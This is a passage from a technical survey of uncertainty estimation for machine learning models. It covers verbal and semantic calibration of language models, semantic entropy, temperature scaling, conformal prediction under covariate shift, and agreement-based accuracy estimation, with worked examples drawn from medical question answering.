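Confidence stated in words can follow a different pattern, because the model writes the number after it has reasoned. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They asked each model to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The true probabilities come from US life tables.

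| Models | Average stated confidence | True average probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

Some of the chat models were older and smaller, so training for reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that semantic calibration can get worse without verbal calibration also getting worse.

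### Semantic entropy

A user may care less about exact percentages than about which answers to distrust. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the same idea of grouping answers, but compute the entropy of the whole distribution over groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. (They use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The simplest version estimates P(c) as the share of samples in each group, so it works with services that return only text.

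Suppose ten sampled answers to a question about a drug's target fall into three groups. Seven name one protein, two name another, and one names a third. The semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.16 bits.

If all ten answers were worded differently, entropy computed over exact strings would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, even if they all named the same protein, in which case semantic entropy would be 0. If the three dissenting answers had agreed with each other, the largest group would still have 70% of the answers, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.88 bits.

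Farquhar and colleagues tested six post-trained models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the models' internal features reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such training. The spread of sampled answers therefore helps rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, even in post-trained models, whose probabilities are often miscalibrated.

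The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If the model has learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, so the method misses the error. The ten samples also come from the same weights, so they can't reveal errors that separately trained ensemble members would disagree about. Entropy can also be high when the answer is correct. In one of their examples, some answers gave the full date of a television service's launch and others gave only the year. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

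### The forecaster who always states the base rate

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Another forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

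| | Always 30% | 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for separating wet days from dry ones | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Brier score for rain | 0.21 | 0.09 |

A standard identity shows where the difference lies. Let f be the overall frequency of rain and f_p its frequency on days when the forecast is p. Then

Brier score = average of (p − f_p)² + f(1 − f) − average of (f_p − f)².

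The first term is calibration error, and the second is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. The third, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.12 for the second.

For language models, a question corresponds to a day and a correct answer to rain. Semantic calibration implies that the first term is small but does not constrain the third. The same limitation applied to the earlier model that gave 0.6 in contexts where the true probability was sometimes 0.9 and sometimes 0.3.

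Training a model only to reduce its calibration error can turn it into a base-rate forecaster. In one experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), this training brought calibration error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. Training only on correct answers gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration.

The opposite case, good ranking without calibration, also exists. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, added a small output to image networks already pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For two training images, of which the first has the higher classification loss, they minimise

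max(0, 0.1 − (u₁ − u₂))

where u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainty scores. The penalty disappears once the harder image scores at least 0.1 higher. Only the order counts, so the scores are not probabilities. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because nobody can calibrate a score for a task that is still unknown.

The scores worked well on eleven of twelve datasets that the output had not been trained on. On the three best, the AUROC for detecting misplaced images was between 0.74 and 0.76, compared with 0.79 on the pretraining data. The scores rose when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred or partly covered the images, but were about the same on new datasets as on familiar ones. The team concludes that the scores capture aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. A user could rely on them to flag a blurred photograph of a horse, but probably not a sharp photograph of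 an animal missing from the pretraining data.

### A different mix of questions

Suppose a model gives every answer about medicines a confidence of 0.8, and is right on 85% of questions about old drugs and 35% of questions about new ones. On a test where 90% of the questions concern old drugs, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated on that test. In a clinic where half the questions concern new drugs, its accuracy is 0.60, but its confidence is still 0.8.

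In general, the accuracy of answers given confidence p is

a(p) = Σ w_g(p) · a_g(p)

where w_g(p) is the share of those answers that belong to group g, and a_g(p) is the accuracy within the group. A calibration test checks the sum for one set of shares. The result carries over to other shares only if a_g(p) equals p in every group, and even then it tells us nothing about groups that the test left out.

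Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to predict that a base model should be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can also tell the kinds apart. Telling school mathematics from trivia is easy, but telling questions about old drugs from questions about new ones may be much harder. Strictly, the theory covers only the training distribution, and they expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but in a multiple-choice format.

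The calibration error of post-trained models depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Across all of Michael and colleagues' question sets, the eleven models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. On the hardest lifespan questions, their stated probability was 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so a harder mix of questions lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence.

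Newer models can be overconfident too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories, with the evidence either easy to find or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence range. For those answers, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across all six laboratories, 120 of the 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

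Not every large model is overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated of the models tested and was underconfident on all four types of question.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and state its chance of settling each one, with 50% as the minimum. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%, a gap of 51 percentage points compared with about 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the evidence test. Because the model chose the problems itself, the list probably favoured those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

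The probabilities still had some value for ranking. The AUROC was 0.714, although nine successes are too few to estimate it precisely. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. Its Brier score was 0.351. A forecaster who gave every problem the base rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093 without ranking them at all, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

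Training a model to state its confidence only partly corrects miscalibration under distribution shift. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to report confidence before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though errors remained. A correction can also fail outside the data used to fit it. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method was well calibrated on data like its calibration set but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities after a shift between mathematics datasets.

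Even the ranking of answers by confidence may become unreliable under distribution shift. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that look up medical documents only when the model's confidence is low. The table gives accuracy without documents, then the AUROC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence comes from token probabilities for Qwen2.5-32B and from the numbers the other models stated.

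| Model | Licensing exam questions | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.2% / 0.781 | 14.8% / 0.506 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% / 0.869 | 57.5% / 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% / 0.842 | 45.0% / 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% / 0.815 | 31.0% / 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% / 0.542 | 41.0% / 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% / 0.461 | 30.5% / 0.493 |

She and colleagues call the high AUROCs good calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The result for Qwen2.5-32B is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the specialist questions have ten options, so guessing would get 10% right, and no signal can pick out lucky guesses. Another table in the paper also gives 0.45 for the same signal. Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 are better evidence, because they scored far above chance and their ranking still deteriorated sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 ranked poorly even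 on the exam questions, but they made only 8 and 18 mistakes on 200 questions each, too few for a reliable figure.

Giving Qwen2.5-32B documents raised its accuracy on the specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, but its confidence was not a useful guide to which questions needed them. A model that stated the base rate of about 15% for every specialist question would have been enough here, because it would have fallen below any sensible threshold and looked up documents each time. She and colleagues recommend always looking up documents, regardless of the model's confidence, when its calibration on the intended questions is unknown.

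## Uncertainty relative to a sample from deployment

To check whether a model's confidence is reliable on the questions it will be used to answer, a developer can collect a few hundred of those questions and label them with the right answers. The methods in this section use such a sample as the reference distribution. They treat the model as a fixed function, so they do not need its pretraining data.

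### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits z by a positive number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled sample. With two classes, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

Guo and colleagues found that this one number lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single number with a full matrix of weights, raised the ECE to 25.5%. It has about 10,000 parameters on this task and overfitted the 5,000 validation images.

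Dividing every score by the same positive number T leaves their order unchanged, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. It also describes a risk with small samples. If the model makes no mistakes on the sample, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model becomes completely certain of every answer. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

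A single temperature can't correct opposite errors in different groups of inputs. In the earlier clinic example, the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 but was right on 85% of questions about old drugs, 35% of those about new ones and 60% overall. If these are yes-or-no questions, a temperature of about 3.4 lowers every confidence to 0.6. This reduces the calibration error on the clinic's questions to zero, but the confidence is still 25 points too low for old drugs and 25 points too high for new ones. With two classes, temperature scaling also doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence.

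Developers have used the method on language models to restore some of the calibration lost in post-training. The result still depends on the sample, and in the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, the correction failed as the images became more corrupted.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers in place of a single answer with a probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, which is called the coverage. The split version works with any finished classifier. With 499 labelled examples and a target of 90%, the steps are:

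1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives it.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the 499 examples.
3. Sort the scores and take number (499 + 1) × 0.9 = 450, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n examples and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the kth score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the 450th score is 0.88, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.12. A clear photograph of a horse might get the set {horse}, and a blurred photograph of a deer with probabilities of 0.55 for deer, 0.25 for horse and 0.13 for dog would get all three labels.

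The guarantee rests on exchangeability. Write Z₁, …, Z₄₉₉ for the labelled examples, each an input with its correct answer, and Z₅₀₀ for the new case. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to 500,

(Z₁, …, Z₅₀₀) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(500)).

Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. If it holds and no two scores are equal, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500 among all the scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when that rank is 450 or lower, which has a probability of 450/500 = 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

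This argument doesn't require the model to be good or its pretraining data to resemble the task. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) makes this point about CLIP. Coverage still holds when the pretraining data doesn't match the task, but the sets can be larger and therefore less useful. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary conformal prediction with CLIP, at about 95% coverage, produces sets that average between 1.4 and 24.7 labels, depending on the dataset.

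If the labelled examples leaked into the pretraining data, the model would score better on them than on new cases, and the threshold would be too strict. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the calibration labels has the same effect. They instead adapt CLIP's outputs using the calibration images and the new images together, treating both alike. In tests on 15 datasets, this made the prediction sets up to 20% smaller.

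The sample should also have the same class frequencies as deployment. Researchers who adapt CLIP usually collect equal numbers of examples per class, but *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) keeps the natural frequencies to preserve exchangeability.

### Coverage is an average

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. If 90% of a clinic's questions concern old drugs, where coverage is 95%, and 10% concern new drugs, where coverage is 45%, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The guarantee holds, but a doctor who asks about a new drug gets a set without the right answer 55% of the time.

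The coverage guarantee is also an average over the samples the developer might have drawn. With 499 examples, the long-run coverage of one fixed threshold lies between about 87% and 93% for roughly 95% of samples.

A developer who knows the groups in advance can compute a separate threshold for each, but every group then needs its own labelled examples. For a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine examples has no valid threshold, so the method has to output every label.

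### Weighting the sample for covariate shift

If new drugs come to make up half the questions, the coverage in the example falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore it without new labels when only the mix of inputs has changed. They give each labelled example a weight equal to the density ratio

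w(x) = density of x in deployment / density of x in the calibration sample.

For old drugs the ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and for new drugs it is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold is the smallest score for which the examples with that score or lower have at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score the method treats as higher than all the others because the correct answer is still unknown.

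The pretraining density does not appear in the ratio. A developer can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs and using its predicted odds.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, where a linear model predicted the loudness and the output was an interval. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the values without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%, although the coverage varied more from split to split. This is because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which they estimate as

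(Σ w)² / Σ w².

With 449 questions about old drugs and 50 about new ones, the formula gives about 180 instead of 499.

The method requires every kind of input that occurs in deployment to have a positive density in the calibration sample. *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops a practical way to estimate the weights, states the same condition. If the sample contains no questions about new drugs, reweighting the questions about older drugs cannot show how well the model answers questions about new ones. If the ratio is very large but finite, the method is still safe. In the example, a new question with a ratio above about 55 would hold more than a tenth of the total weight, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every answer. This protection is lost if the ratio is underestimated, which is likely for inputs that are rare in the data used to estimate it.

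Weighting also can't correct for answers that have changed, because the density of the questions stays the same.

### Open-ended answers

A language model that writes free text has no list of labels to choose from, so most methods sample several answers and select a set from among them. If none of the sampled answers is right, no threshold can produce a set that contains a right answer, just as a classifier without a giraffe label cannot classify a giraffe correctly.

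Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest error rate that a given number of samples allows:

α_min = (number of calibration questions with no right answer among the samples) / (n + 1)

If the model never produces the right answer to 100 of 499 questions, the minimum error rate is 100/500 = 20%, so 90% coverage is impossible. Their calibration rule also counts the new question as a possible failure, which raises the lowest error rate it can certify to 20.2%. In tests with five language models on six datasets, they report that the coverage held whenever the target error rate was above the minimum.

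Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, tries to predict which questions are out of reach. The method has the model rephrase or clarify a question in several ways, samples answers to each version, and groups them by meaning. A separate classifier predicts from the question alone whether any group will match the right answer, and the threshold uses only calibration questions that pass this test. If a share ρ of the questions that pass still have no right answer among the samples, the coverage for questions that pass is

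between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ.

With a 90% target and ρ = 0.2, it lies between 70% and 80%. The experiments covered 30 combinations of datasets and models, with model sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Average coverage was 65% over all questions and 74% over those predicted to be answerable. The classifier helps, but both figures are below 90%.

A labelled sample reveals false claims that the model repeats in every answer, which semantic entropy misses. Each one counts as a failure, so the developer learns how common they are, but not which future answers they will affect.

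Another approach, conformal factuality, keeps a single long answer but splits it into separate claims and deletes those with low scores. Li and colleagues object that the remaining claims may be too vague to be useful. The claims used for calibration should also come from the model in use. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests how much this matters by comparing calibration on claims written by GPT-4 and on claims written by the open model under test.

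### Calibration images from the web

Because CLIP needs only the names of the categories, a user may have a task before anyone has labelled a single example. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multimodal Foundation Models using Public Internet Data*, collect the calibration sample from an image search:

1. Search for each category name and keep the top 50 images that have text around them.
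2. Estimate from the text and the image how plausible each category is as the label, and how likely the image is to be irrelevant, such as a chart.
3. Repeatedly draw labels according to these plausibilities, dropping images that are probably irrelevant.
4. Compute a conformal threshold over all the draws.

They tested this with a biomedical version of CLIP. The table gives the coverage for a 90% target, then the average number of categories in the set.

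| Calibration sample | Skin conditions, 114 categories | Microscope images, 25 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Web images, search term taken as the label | 87.4% / 70.6 | 87.1% / 15.1 |
| Web images with plausibilities | 90.2% / 78.7 | 98.2% / 18.3 |
| Labelled images from the test dataset | 89.3% / 76.6 | 90.7% / 15.9 |

Dutta and colleagues call the set sizes satisfactory, but a doctor gains little from a list of 79 possible skin conditions out of 114. Labelled images from the right dataset gave sets of almost the same size, so the sets were large because the model could not distinguish the conditions, rather than because the images came from the web. Conformal prediction was still useful because it revealed this problem.

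Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that web images are not exchangeable with the images seen in deployment, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Searching for 50 images per category also makes rare conditions as common as ordinary ones in the calibration set. Coverage was 90.2% on one dataset, which is encouraging, but 98.2% on the other, so the method can miss its target by eight points, in this case by being too cautious. Measuring the error on a new task requires labelled images from that task, which could themselves be used for calibration.

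### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Unlabelled inputs from deployment are usually much cheaper than labelled ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), found a way to estimate accuracy from them. On many shifts, the accuracy of different networks on shifted data is close to a linear function of their accuracy on familiar data, after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

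Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and makes the relationship straighter. When this line exists, the rate at which two networks give the same answer also follows a line, with nearly the same a and b. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to pairs of models and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on familiar data.

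Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.44, so two models that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 80% of shifted ones. A model that is 85% accurate on familiar inputs should then be about 72% accurate on shifted ones, since Φ(1.036 − 0.44) = Φ(0.596) ≈ 0.72.

The method needs models whose errors differ enough, and copies of one pretrained model might agree too often. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by varying one source of difference at a time. The table gives the average error of the estimate as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 76% when the true score is 80% counts as a 5% error. The image models were linear classifiers on CLIP's features, and the text models were fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

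| What differs between the models | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Inference between sentences (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Models that differed only in the order or choice of their training data agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on familiar ones, so accuracy estimated from the line hardly falls. Starting the final layer from different random weights produced enough disagreement to avoid this, though the paper offers no theory of why. Models fine-tuned from different pretrained language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also fell on a common line.

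With a varied collection of models, the estimates were mostly more accurate than those based on a model's confidence. On the Reddit questions, the error was about 3.5%, compared with 9.2% for the best confidence-based method. One exception was ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, where the error was 8.4%, compared with 3.0% for one confidence-based method.

These comparisons leave out shifts where the agreement points did not lie close to a line. The excluded shifts include Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different cameras). A developer can check the linear fit without labels, and a poor fit is a reason not to trust the estimate. The method also failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the paper did not test long-form writing.

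In *On the Out of Distribution Robustness of Foundation Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on medical scans, using models that outline an organ or lesion. Neither accuracy on familiar scans nor agreement had a strong linear relationship with performance on scans from other sources. A separate network trained to estimate uncertainty predicted that performance better. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also concludes that neither linear relationship holds for every kind of shift.

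Even where the linear relationship holds, it gives the accuracy on a whole set of inputs and does not identify which answers are wrong. It also does not show when the right answers have changed.

### A use that changes every month

Suppose a service answers clinicians' questions about medicines, and its developer calibrates it on 499 questions from January. In February, the mix of questions shifts, a new drug comes onto the market, and the recommended dose of an old one changes. Weighting the January questions can correct for the new mix, but not for the new dose or the new drug, which doesn't appear in the January sample.

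The developer could label a fresh sample every month. A weekly sample of 124 questions would follow changes more closely for about the same amount of labelling, but the coverage of one threshold could easily fall between 85% and 95%. If clinicians report whether each set contained the right answer, the service can instead adjust the threshold continually, for instance raising it by 0.009 after every miss and lowering it by 0.001 after every success. These adjustments cancel out when one set in ten misses the right answer. This controls the long-run error rate, but the sets for the first questions about a new drug may still miss the right answer. Researchers test such methods on artificial streams of questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), for example, uses a stream of 30,000 questions that switches between two trivia collections, with models that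 may decline to answer.

The model can change too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the sampling temperature and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Across eight small language models and four datasets, changing these settings after calibration altered the scores enough that tests using the same settings as calibration substantially overstated reliability. A developer who rents a model from another company may not learn of such a change, and should recalibrate whenever one is likely.

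### An assistant without a defined use

The developer of a general assistant can draw a sample from last month's conversations, but the coverage is then an average over programming, medical questions, translation and many other uses. A nurse can infer very little about an answer on drug doses from 90% coverage over this mixture. Separate thresholds for each use would be more informative, but the developer would need a random sample of about 50,000 conversations to get 499 examples of a use that makes up 1% of the traffic. Many requests, such as those for a poem or advice on a quarrel, also have no single right answer to label.

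Future use is also unlikely to be exchangeable with past use, because people bring new kinds of tasks to an assistant as they discover what it can do. Weighting can't correct for tasks that nobody had tried when the developer drew the sample. A hospital that uses the same assistant only for questions about the drugs it stocks is in a better position, because it can collect and label 499 of those questions and do so again when its stock changes.
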